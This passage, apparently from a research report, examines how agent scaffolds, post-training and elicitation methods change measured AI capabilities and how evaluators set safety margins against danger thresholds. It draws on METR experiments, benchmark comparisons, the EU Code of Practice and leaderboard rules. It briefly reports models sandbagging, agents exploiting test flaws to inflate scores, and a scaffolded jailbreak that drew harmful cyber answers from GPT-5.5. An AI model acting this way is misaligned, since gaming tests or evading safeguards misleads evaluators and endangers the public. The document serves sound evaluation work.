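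The result is worse if sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing altogether is then about 0.1 for the better tests, where k = 2 below level 6 and e^(−(2 + 0.4)) ≈ 0.09. It is about 0.4 for the weaker tests, where k = 0.5 below level 6 and e^(−(0.5 + 0.4)) ≈ 0.41.

A poor scaffold has the same effect as a low k, since the agent fails tasks that the model could do with a better one. Bova and colleagues don't model scaffolds separately, and their numbers are only illustrative. Their time steps are units of AI progress with no fixed length in months. They also assume that tests never make a system look more dangerous than it is, so their model includes the harm from late warnings but not from false ones.

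### Safety margins

A safety margin is an allowance for capability gains that others may find later. A developer can apply it by raising the measured score or by lowering the threshold that triggers safeguards. In METR's example protocol, which uses the first method, testers measure the model's time horizon, adjust it for the further elicitation that others might do, and compare the result with the threshold. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights needs a separate adjustment, because other people may fine-tune the model.

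Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, and testers measure a model's horizon at 16 hours. The model would reach the threshold if later scaffolds lengthened its horizon 2.5-fold (40 / 16).

But a measured horizon is uncertain. If the confidence interval runs up to 30 hours, the true horizon could be 30 hours, and a 1.3-fold gain (40 / 30) would be enough to reach the threshold. A scaffold that lengthened the horizon by half would take a 16-hour model to 24 hours but a 30-hour model to 45, over the threshold. An assessor who compares only the 16-hour estimate with the threshold would miss this. For this reason, METR tells testers in its protocol to track confidence intervals and, if the interval includes the threshold, either to repeat the tests or to treat the model as above it.

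Gains of this size have occurred. By a rough conversion using METR's formula, GPT-5.4 nano's gain from Codex on SWE-bench Pro would lengthen its horizon about 1.8-fold, which is within a margin of 2.5 but not one of 1.3. Opus 4.5's nearly fivefold gain from Claude Code on CORE-Bench would exceed both. However, a tester who had already tried Codex or Claude Code would have captured these gains. The margin only needs to cover what outsiders find beyond the testers' best result, so a team that has searched thoroughly can justify a smaller one.

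Developers rarely explain how they choose their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% for its description of how its assessments account for later enhancements. The framework mentions a "safety buffer" but doesn't specify which enhancements it covers or what forecasts support its size. According to the review, enhancements scale more easily with reasoning models, since users can often make them more capable by using more computation.

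### Compute-equivalent gain

To choose a margin, an assessor needs some idea of how much a model can improve after its initial training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for measuring such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the amount of extra training computation that would have had the same effect.

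Suppose a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score, and adding a technique raises that score. Let C′ be the training computation that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C. If a model with a web browser does as well as a plain model trained with five times the computation, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues didn't run experiments. They calculated gains from other groups' published results, and most were above 5:

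| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training cost | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine (Toolformer) | more than 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about time | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold that explores several options (LATS) | more than 10 on programming problems | none | about 80 times |
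| A second model that rates 100 proposed solutions | more than 26 on mathematics problems | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. An improvement that costs a tenth of a percent of that would cost $50,000, which many more outsiders could afford. Rules that apply only to large training runs would miss this kind of improvement.

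The estimates are too unreliable to set a margin directly. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points, and Davidson and colleagues assumed that it had ten times the training computation. LATS beat ReAct by 39 points, so they calculated that the gain was equivalent to multiplying training computation by 10^(39/15), or about 400. This extrapolates from only two data points. The same method gives a factor of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques on mathematics problems, which they consider implausible.

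A high figure can also mean that extra training computation does little for the task. Agent scaffolds are the hardest case, because a model without tools can't browse the web or run code, however long its training. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead, but they had little data for this. They also expect the combined gain from several techniques to be smaller than the product of the separate gains.

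In a later proposal for the risk assessment group SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how the gain grows over time. An assessor could use this trend to forecast how capable a published or stolen model might become in, say, two years. They concluded that they didn't have enough data. They recommended experiments that test how well different techniques combine, and experiments that use benchmarks of dangerous abilities instead of averages over ordinary tasks.

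### The case for smaller margins

The main objection to large margins is that when a better scaffold is published, both attackers and testers can use it. Redwood Research makes this point about lone terrorists, who would mostly depend on public methods. A team that continues testing therefore keeps its lead over them as the field advances. The objection is weaker for open-weight models, because a later test can't reverse their release, and for well-funded groups that keep their methods private.

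Competent scaffolds also tend to give similar scores. METR found only small gains from scaffolding GPT-4, and Guo and colleagues report that developers' own setups scored 2 to 4 points higher than the best open scaffolds for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that future agents may rely less on scaffolds because training will make them competent at such tasks, although they call this very uncertain. If they are right, an assessment with a decent scaffold would miss less of a model's capabilities, and the margin could shrink.

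Large margins can also trigger safeguards too early. In the example with the 40-hour threshold, a fivefold margin would trigger safeguards at 8 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, leading models would take about 300 days to go from 8 hours to 40. Leading models released in that period would face extra safeguards before any had measured as dangerous. With a 2.5-fold margin, the period would be about 170 days. Some of these early safeguards would be justified, because outsiders could push the models over the threshold, but others would restrict useful models for no benefit.

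Repeated false alarms could also weaken the response to a real one. Bova and colleagues list the habit of dismissing early warnings as false positives, especially when a deadline is close, as one of the obstacles to good testing.

Monitoring can reduce the need for a large margin. Davidson and colleagues note that a developer that watches how customers use its model can block risky uses as they appear and limit features or the rate of access. This works only for served models, and only if the developer can recognise a dangerous scaffold from the requests it sends.

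METR suggests that when a model crosses a cautious threshold, the developer should often pause and build more thorough tests before taking expensive protective measures, because the alarm may be false. METR warns that a developer under pressure could design these tests to give the result it wants, and recommends that independent experts examine them.

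## Whether scaffolding or training drives progress

The right size for a safety margin depends on what makes agents better. If the improvement comes mainly from training, later scaffolds will add little to a finished model, and a small margin is enough. If much of it comes from scaffolds, a model could become far more capable in the years after its release without any change to its weights. In March 2024, METR tried to measure the two effects separately. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it varied the post-training and the scaffold while keeping the same base model.

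### METR's GPT-4 experiment

METR compared a version of GPT-4 that had gone through only its initial training with the version OpenAI first released in March 2023 and the June 2023 update. It also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo to measure the gain from one model generation to the next. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because that model was probably built on a different base model, so any gain could have come from better initial training.

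The models ran in four scaffolds that roughly retrace a year of METR's own development work:

- The basic scaffold had a short prompt, read the model's actions from plain text and offered only Bash and Python.
- The chat scaffold used OpenAI's message format and its built-in syntax for tool calls.
- The "all tools" scaffold added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and images, along with better prompts and fewer technical weak points.
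- The most elaborate scaffold had the model propose eight actions at every step, and ran the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a copy of the same model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, and METR had used none of them to develop the scaffolds. Questions and reasoning puzzles made up 61% of the weight, coding and computer administration 36%, and hacking and machine learning the remaining 3%. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, by which point the success rates had levelled off. The main results were:

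| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, most elaborate scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR's scaffold work added 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant but may still be large. If the two error ranges are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to about 16 points.

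The 8 points also include the effect of some training, since METR had to fine-tune the reward model. METR tried its better scaffolds only on models that OpenAI had already post-trained, not on the raw GPT-4, so the experiment can't show how well scaffolding substitutes for post-training.

METR also tried two public scaffolds, an August 2023 release of AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the LangChain library. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. The LangChain version did very badly until METR added its own code for handling long outputs and commands that run too long. METR concluded that slightly different prompting or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse. It had hoped to find stronger scaffolds to compare against, but many published agents assume that they can submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks didn't allow.

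METR gave two reasons why its estimates might be too high. First, it had picked tasks that it expected to suit these agents, and it kept some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task it tried. This selection exaggerates the differences between agents of about that strength. Second, METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4, and a better prompt would have narrowed the 25-point gap.

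Other problems could have made the estimates too low. The tasks didn't focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to improve, leaving more easy gains for others. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, which offered one method and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. It hadn't tried some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the main model on human demonstrations. METR had done most of its scaffold work with GPT-4 and then reused it for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have exaggerated the gap between the two models. The scaffold gain would then look too small when measured in model generations.

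METR concluded that testers should make sure a model has had competent post-training before they assess it. It tentatively added that it doesn't seem easy to improve such a model's abilities much further, although it expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

### Model upgrades and scaffold changes since 2024

More recently, Guo and colleagues collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified. With one scaffold, SWE-agent with extra tools, the score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4, released about seven months later. With mini-SWE-agent, the score also rose by 24 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

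Changing the scaffold around a single model sometimes seems to help almost as much as using a better-trained model. GPT-4o scored 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, a fixed procedure that locates the fault, writes a repair and checks it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%. But the 33.6% entry dates from June 2024, so it must use an older version of the model than the October 2024 one used elsewhere in the table. The model's scores in the other five scaffolds are within 4.6 points of one another.

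The survey's row for "Opus 4 / 4.5" has a similar problem, because it combines the two models and so shows a spread of 4.4 points among open scaffolds. With Opus 4.5 alone, the two open scaffolds are 0.8 points apart. On this benchmark, recent model upgrades have raised scores around five times as much as switching from one decent scaffold to another. This comparison is broader than METR's, because an upgrade includes more or better initial training as well as post-training.

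Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives a less one-sided picture. Guo and colleagues' figures include two OpenAI models in the same two scaffolds:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.9% |

Upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 adds 18.8 points in Terminus-2 and 13.3 in Codex. Moving from Terminus-2 to Codex adds 14.4 points for GPT-5 and 8.9 for GPT-5.2. Starting from GPT-5 in Terminus-2, making both changes adds 27.7 points, less than the 33.2-point sum of the separate gains, so the gains overlap. We would expect this if training had taught GPT-5.2 some of what Codex supplies. GPT-5.2 also had fewer failures left to fix, but this can explain only part of the overlap, because Codex multiplies the odds of success by 1.8 for GPT-5 and only 1.4 for GPT-5.2. The comparison is rough because the entries come from a public leaderboard and may differ in settings.

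Among 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points, about as much as OpenAI's models gained in the four months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. All these scaffolds were available at about the same time, so the gap measures how much a careless choice of scaffold can understate a model's capabilities. A team that tries several scaffolds can recover most of that gap before release. A safety margin depends on how fast scaffolds improve from year to year, which this gap doesn't measure.

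On some tasks the scaffold matters more than the model. WebArena tests agents on working copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites. GPT-4o scored 31.4% in a general scaffold called BrowserGym and 54.6% in WebOperator, a specialised one. Gemini 3 Pro, which is a year and a half newer, scored 51.2% in BrowserGym, so changing the scaffold improved on GPT-4o's 31.4% by more than changing to the newer model did. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since Guo and colleagues warn that WebArena results are for complete systems with different search budgets. Still, a web agent depends heavily on how the scaffold shows it a page and lets it click, and a bare command line doesn't solve that problem.

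### What a scaffold gain is worth in months

One way to judge the size of a scaffold gain is to estimate how long the field would take to make the same progress with new models. METR updated its time-horizon trend on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week.

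A scaffold that multiplies the horizon by k is worth

months = 3.6 × log₂ k.

A 1.5-fold gain is 0.585 doublings (log₂ 1.5), or about 2.1 months of progress. The nearly fivefold gain that Opus 4.5 got from Claude Code on CORE-Bench would equal about eight months if it carried over to the time horizon.

The same 1.5-fold gain equaled more months of progress when progress was slower. METR's original trend, published in March 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months, so the gain would equal about four months of progress at that rate.

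The conversion holds up fairly well against two recent reanalyses of METR's data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would change the two months by less than a week. The horizons themselves are much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the conversion uses only the ratio of two horizons, which stays the same if an error multiplies every horizon by the same amount. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't check and that might change the doubling time.

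Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that gains in time horizon are harder to compare among weak models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30, but beyond that point difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. For today's leading models, whose horizons are hours or days long, a 1.5-fold gain is roughly the same improvement wherever it starts.

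A 1.5-fold difference is also about as large as the shifts that can come from changing the test software or the tasks. When METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026, GPT-4o's measured horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 on the same tasks, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, but the difference nearly vanished on the enlarged set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, between the old test and the new one, and METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

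### The dispute over unused potential

Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's ability evaluators fail to elicit. Some argue that it is little, because evaluators' serious work on scaffolds has improved results less than waiting six months for developers to improve post-training would have. They conclude that even the best scaffold of three years from now probably wouldn't change the results drastically.

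The six-month claim is probably right about METR's experiment, with some room for doubt. The scaffold work raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, which multiplies the odds of success, and so roughly the time horizon, by 1.4. (OpenAI's post-training multiplied the odds by about eight.) If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the slower of METR's two estimates for that period, a 1.4-fold gain equals three to four months of progress. If the true gain was 16 points, at the top of the plausible range, the horizon would have doubled, which equals seven months of progress.

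Critics reply that building coding agents isn't METR's main work. The companies behind Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have many more engineers and improve their products constantly. METR's small gain from scaffolding may only reflect what a small team could achieve. The comparison with post-training is also uneven, since OpenAI presumably put far more work into GPT-4 than METR put into its scaffolds.

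They also object to the tasks. Questions and puzzles made up most of the weight in METR's 2024 test, and coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench consist of short, well-specified repairs that a model with a command line can handle. A product may help more on longer, messier work. On this view, evaluators must either use modest scaffolds and risk false reassurance, or compete with the product companies and publish methods that make everyone's agents stronger.

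The objection about tasks seems to me stronger than the one about engineering skill. If METR had lacked that skill, professional products should have beaten its scaffolds on its own tasks, but in February 2026 they didn't.

 The large scaffold gains turn up elsewhere, in reproducing papers, finding memory bugs and using websites, where tools and feedback matter more.

Gundlach and colleagues, whose regression attributed more of the variation in scores to scaffolds than to models, expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so. They could be right even if training steadily replaces what scaffolds do, a process Guo and colleagues call internalisation. Prompting a model to reason step by step was once a valuable technique, for example, but developers now train models to do it unprompted. Scaffolds can stay important as long as engineers keep finding new uses for them, even if later models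 no longer need the earlier ones.

A released model's weights stay the same while scaffolds improve, so a margin added to its measured capabilities has to cover scaffolding gains that the developer's next model will have built in through training.

Some people who expect little from scaffolds worry more about what better post-training could add. Training models to reason at length showed that developers had been leaving a lot of ability unused. Anyone with a model's weights can try better post-training later, and the jump from 5% to 30% that METR reported shows how much this can matter when the original training was poor. Assessments of open-weight models therefore need to allow for gains from fine-tuning, even if scaffolds turn out to add nothing.

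### Margins in three cases

A safety margin has to cover both the capabilities that testers missed and those that other people will add before the next test.

The Terminal-Bench figures give an idea of how much a diligent team misses. If testers had tried every scaffold in Guo and colleagues' resource comparison except the best one for each model, they would have measured 74.6% instead of 78.4% with GPT-5.3-Codex, 74.7% instead of 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, and 74.8% instead of 80.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the same rough conversion, they would have underestimated time horizons by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4.

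What others add later depends on how fast scaffolds improve. If new scaffolds multiply a fixed model's horizon by G each year, an assessment that must hold for t years needs a margin of Gᵗ:

| Yearly gain from new scaffolds | Next test in 4 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3-fold | 1.4 | 3 | 9 |
| 10-fold | 2.2 | 10 | 100 |

The top row shows METR's gain from about a year of scaffold work on GPT-4. The gain in the bottom row would match model progress, which multiplies the time horizon of leading models by about ten each year at a 3.6-month doubling time. Scaffolding could not improve a fixed model at that pace for long, because the model would approach the limit of what its weights allow.

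**If training drives progress**, competent scaffolds give similar scores, so testers can use one general scaffold, such as ReAct, and put their effort into reading transcripts and repairing spurious failures. A served model tested every four months needs a margin of about 1.5 (1.1 × 1.4). Testers should test again when the developer changes the weights, even if the model's name stays the same, as it did when OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023. For open weights, two years of scaffold gains would need a margin of nearly three, plus the allowance for fine-tuning.

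If the assumption is wrong, the developer finds out late. Someone could publish a scaffold like Project Zero's Naptime that takes the model past a danger threshold without any change that would trigger a new test.

**If scaffolding drives progress,** testers need to search seriously for the strongest known elicitation. With scaffolds improving tenfold a year, a served model would need a margin of about 3 (2.2 times 1.4) even with a test every four months. The developer should also test again whenever an outside scaffold clearly beats the testers' best result. For open weights, no practical margin would last two years, so a developer would have to treat any model within reach of the threshold as already over it.

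If training drives progress, this approach wastes money on the search, and the threefold margin triggers safeguards 5.7 months (3.6 × log₂ 3) too early. That is a real drawback, but a developer can lift a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary.

**Developers train the model and scaffold together.** The production scaffold is the natural starting point here, although the evidence that models do best in their own developers' scaffolds is mixed. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.6 its lowest score, 58.0% against a best of 76.4%. Google's Gemini CLI also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its lowest score, 59.4% against a best of 80.2%. A tester who used only these products would have understated the time horizon by a factor of 2.3 for Opus and 2.8 for Gemini.

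Testers should therefore add at least one strong independent scaffold. A margin of about 1.5 is then defensible for a served model, since outsiders can't retrain it to suit their own scaffold. If testers use only the production scaffold, the margin should be closer to 3. Open-weight models again need the separate allowance for fine-tuning.

Joint training also means that the system keeps changing. Guo and colleagues expect developers to update the model, the scaffold and the process that improves them, using records of real use. Each test result then applies to only one pairing of model and scaffold, so the developer must test again for each new model and each major scaffold release.

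| What drives progress | Scaffold to test with | Margin for a served model, tested every 4 months | When else to test | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One competent general scaffold, with spurious failures repaired | About 1.5 | When the weights change | A new scaffold takes the model over a threshold and nobody tests it in time |
| Scaffolding | The strongest from a serious search | About 3 | When an outside scaffold beats the testers' best result | Safeguards come almost six months early, and the search wastes money |
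| Model and scaffold trained together | The production scaffold and a strong independent one | About 1.5, or 3 with the production scaffold alone | At each new model or major scaffold release | The production scaffold hides abilities that others will find |

The margins are rough estimates based on a handful of benchmarks and a conversion that treats the odds of success as proportional to the time horizon. They can also differ by ability. Training seems to dominate in repairing software, and scaffolds have mattered more in using websites and finding memory bugs, so one model might need a margin of 1.5 for repairing software and 3 for the other two.

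An evaluator can find out which case applies by running a year-old model in the newest scaffolds with the same budget. If the model's time horizon has grown 1.4-fold, the small margins are about right, but if it has grown tenfold, they are dangerously small. The obstacle is keeping access to old models. When METR re-estimated its time horizons in January 2026, it covered only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

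## What laws, company policies and evaluators require

Other organizations' rules and requests influence which scaffolds assessors use. The European Union has a rule about elicitation, OpenAI asks outside testers to include a particular scaffold, and several leaderboards fix the scaffold for every model.

### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet the obligations, and its Safety and Security chapter applies to these developers. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy published by the Future of Life Institute,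 a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Appendix 3.2 deals with elicitation. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques that minimise two risks: that testers underestimate the model, and that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging. The examples include adapting the scaffold, the tools and the computing budget, as well as prompting and fine-tuning. Two minimum conditions apply:

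- **Misuse:** the testers' elicitation must match what the likely misusers could do in the scenario under test.
- **Expected use:** the test must match how people will use the model, for example with an equivalent scaffold or tools. Developers have to consider the products they are planning, and products that already use similar models if they know of them and can't exclude a similar use.

These conditions can call for different scaffolds. Suppose a developer plans to ship a model in a coding product that asks permission before it runs commands, and one of the developer's risk scenarios is a criminal group breaking into company networks. The developer would test the coding product to cover expected use, but to cover misuse it would need to test whatever such a group could assemble, perhaps a specialised hacking scaffold with no permission step and many attempts per target. In one of Palisade's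 hacking contests, the specialised agent CAI solved four times as many challenges as Claude Code, so a developer that tested only its product could miss much of the model's hacking ability.

If the likely misuser is a novice, the product may be stronger than anything that person could build, and one test could meet both conditions. The developer still couldn't use a weak scaffold, because the conditions are minimums and the state-of-the-art requirement also applies. The Code's introduction allows a less advanced method only where it can conclusively rule out the risk, which a low score in a minimal scaffold doesn't do.

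Under the Code, testers should also get the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, enough computation for long runs and reruns, and engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that lower the score. Its example of an appropriate period for most evaluations is at least 20 business days. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified or the model counts as "similarly safe" to one already assessed.

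A poor scaffold could lead a developer to claim that exemption wrongly. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, with a margin for measurement error, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. A developer with only o1-preview's scores in METR's basic scaffold could have concluded that the model was no riskier than those already public. The strengths METR saw in o1-preview's transcripts should have ruled out the exemption, but a tester who looked only at the scores would have missed them.

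Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify. The Code suggests basing these trigger points on time, training computation, user access or affordances, which include access to tools. A developer could therefore make a major scaffold release a trigger, though the suggestions don't require it. Doing so would address Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' complaint that safety frameworks schedule tests around training.

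### What developers reported

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute checked what eight developers had published about their tests against Appendix 3.2. It found relevant information from three of the developers. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a helpful-only model is a version trained to follow instructions without refusing.

| | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
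|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Resets and automatic summaries in cyber tests, agent scaffolds in CBRN tests | Used "where relevant", tests not specified | Used in cyber, machine learning and deception tests |
| Extra computation | Flexible token limits in cyber tests, five attempts in a virology test | Twelve attempts in cyber tests, several in AI research tests | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests, 50 in deception tests |
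| Fine-tuned or helpful-only models | Helpful-only models in CBRN tests | Helpful-only models among others, tests not specified | None listed |
| Prompting | Revised after failures in CBRN tests | Used "where relevant", tests not specified | Used in CBRN and cyber tests |

The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are "Not Mentioned". These companies may have done elicitation work without publishing it, and not all eight companies had signed the Code. But the lack of published information matters most for Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6, because anyone can download their weights.

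The three fuller reports are hard to compare. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts and a 72% chance in twelve. Google DeepMind's machine learning tests included 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, which both total about 32 hours but split the time differently. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's phrase "where relevant" whether GPT-5's scaffold was any good in the test that mattered.

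### OpenAI's requests to outside testers

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that testers choose a scaffold based on the claim they want to support. To show what a system can do, they should use the strongest credible setup. To compare systems, they should use one scaffold for all of them or a fixed set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should build the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could manage.

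OpenAI describes an attack that needed its own scaffold. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 answer harmful cyber requests, then used Codex to write a scaffold that inserted the jailbreak and kept it in place across turns. Testers who typed the same requests into the ordinary product might have judged the safeguards much stronger.

OpenAI asks capability testers to run at least a common baseline in Codex when they assess its models. Such a baseline would have helped with GPT-5.4 nano, which did much better in Codex than with a bare command line. But a Codex baseline may not be enough, since METR measured a much longer time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its own scaffold than in Codex.

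OpenAI also suggests Codex as a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents from different companies, since its code is public and testers can hold it fixed. This suggestion is harder to accept because OpenAI developed Codex for its own models. The Harness-Bench results suggest that any bias towards OpenAI's models is small, but testers can avoid this concern by including an independent scaffold.

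In its playbook, OpenAI also recommends that testers report a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget tested. For example, when the AI Security Institute raised the budget in its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI also recommends considering the expected cost of a success. If an attempt costs $20 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $400 on average, which many attackers could afford.

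### METR's working practice

METR's time-horizon tests show what an independent evaluator can do in practice. After choosing a scaffold and fixing spurious failures on its small development set, METR runs the agent six times on each test task, or about 1,000 runs in all. Six runs are enough to separate tasks the agent solves reliably from those it solves by luck, because an agent with an even chance of solving a task would get the same result in all six runs only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶).

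The runs could finish in a day, but METR often has to restart them because its software breaks or a task needs repair. It then checks whether the agent had enough tokens. Language models, keyword searches and staff look for cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting successes that exploited flaws in the tests.

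The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, compared with four working weeks in the Code's example. METR doesn't list fine-tuning among its steps, although the Code lists it as a technique and METR's own 2024 guidelines begin with it. Omitting fine-tuning is reasonable for a measure meant mainly to compare models that developers have already trained as agents, but it makes the published horizon less suitable as a limit on what someone with the weights could achieve.

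With open-weight models, METR also has to find a company that runs the model correctly and doesn't keep its private tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or in a compressed form that weakens it. It advises testers to compare a few early results with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. A tester who skips this check could spend weeks improving a scaffold to make up for a badly served model.

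### Leaderboards that fix the scaffold

Public leaderboards usually aim to compare models, so many restrict scaffolds. The SWE-bench Pro leaderboard uses one scaffold for every model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. It found that changing only the scaffold could shift GPT-5's score on that benchmark by 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15.

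ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, started with one of the strictest rules, which excludes scaffolds built for the games from the official leaderboard (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation wants to measure the model's general intelligence, and a scaffold written for these games reflects much of its designers' intelligence. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University that supports the rule. With a hand-made scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a game environment the designers knew and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

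The ARC Prize Foundation still sees value in scaffold research and expects the most general ideas to move from scaffolds built by outsiders into developers' products and then into the models. It lists such work on a separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts only general-purpose, reproducible systems. ARC-AGI-3 scores there are normally self-reported.

ARC Prize has since loosened its official rules to allow results from two scaffolds, which it labels and reports separately. The Standard scaffold is a minimal interface, the same for every company, in which the model can keep notes as it plays. The Provider Adapter scaffold uses the developer's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests and shortening long histories. OpenAI credits these two features with tripling its scores, so a reader who ignored the label could mistake a change of scaffold for a better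 model. Neither scaffold gives the model extra tools by default, and web search stays off because it could leak the private games.

Two scores per model work better than one here. The Standard score comes from testing every company's model under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a developer's customers can get. But ARC Prize caps each official evaluation at $10,000 and doesn't average over repeated runs. Given the noise that Lehmann and Vahdati measured on the public games, a lead of a few points on the leaderboard may be due to chance.

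ARC Prize will also verify a few exceptional community systems if the whole solution is open source and runs within cost and time limits. It tests them on hidden games and accepts an ARC-AGI-3 score only if it is within 15 points of the score on the public games. A scaffold that scored 100 on the public games and 70 on the hidden ones would fail, as it should if it was fitted to the games its designers had seen.

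### Proposals for disclosure

Fixing the scaffold makes a leaderboard consistent, but doesn't help someone who compares scores from different publications. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes that every result come with a Harness Card, a description of the scaffold under seven headings:

- execution, including the sandbox and the limits on steps
- tools and their error messages
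- context, including how the scaffold shortens and retrieves history
- scheduling, meaning the main loop and its rules for retrying
- observability, or what the scaffold records
- verification, such as checks on the model's output
- governance, including permissions and human approval

The paper also recommends that evaluators choose one of two designs. They can use the same scaffold for all models, which gives a ranking valid only for that scaffold, or they can test at least two models in at least two scaffolds and report how much of the variation in results comes from the models and how much from the scaffolds.

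To demonstrate the second design, Yunbei Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three scaffolds:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The improved scaffold shortens the history, simplifies the tools and retries failed calls. The full scaffold adds checks at every step and can return to an earlier state. On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. The team had picked similar models and deliberately different scaffolds, which made a high ratio likely.

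Zhang and colleagues also compare pairs of models under two scaffolds, and count six reversals of order in nine comparisons. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one attempt out of 200. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that a good scaffold helps all three models, by 8.5 to 13 points, than that it changes their order. Readers can work this out only because the paper published every score and the number of runs, which supports the paper's own proposal.

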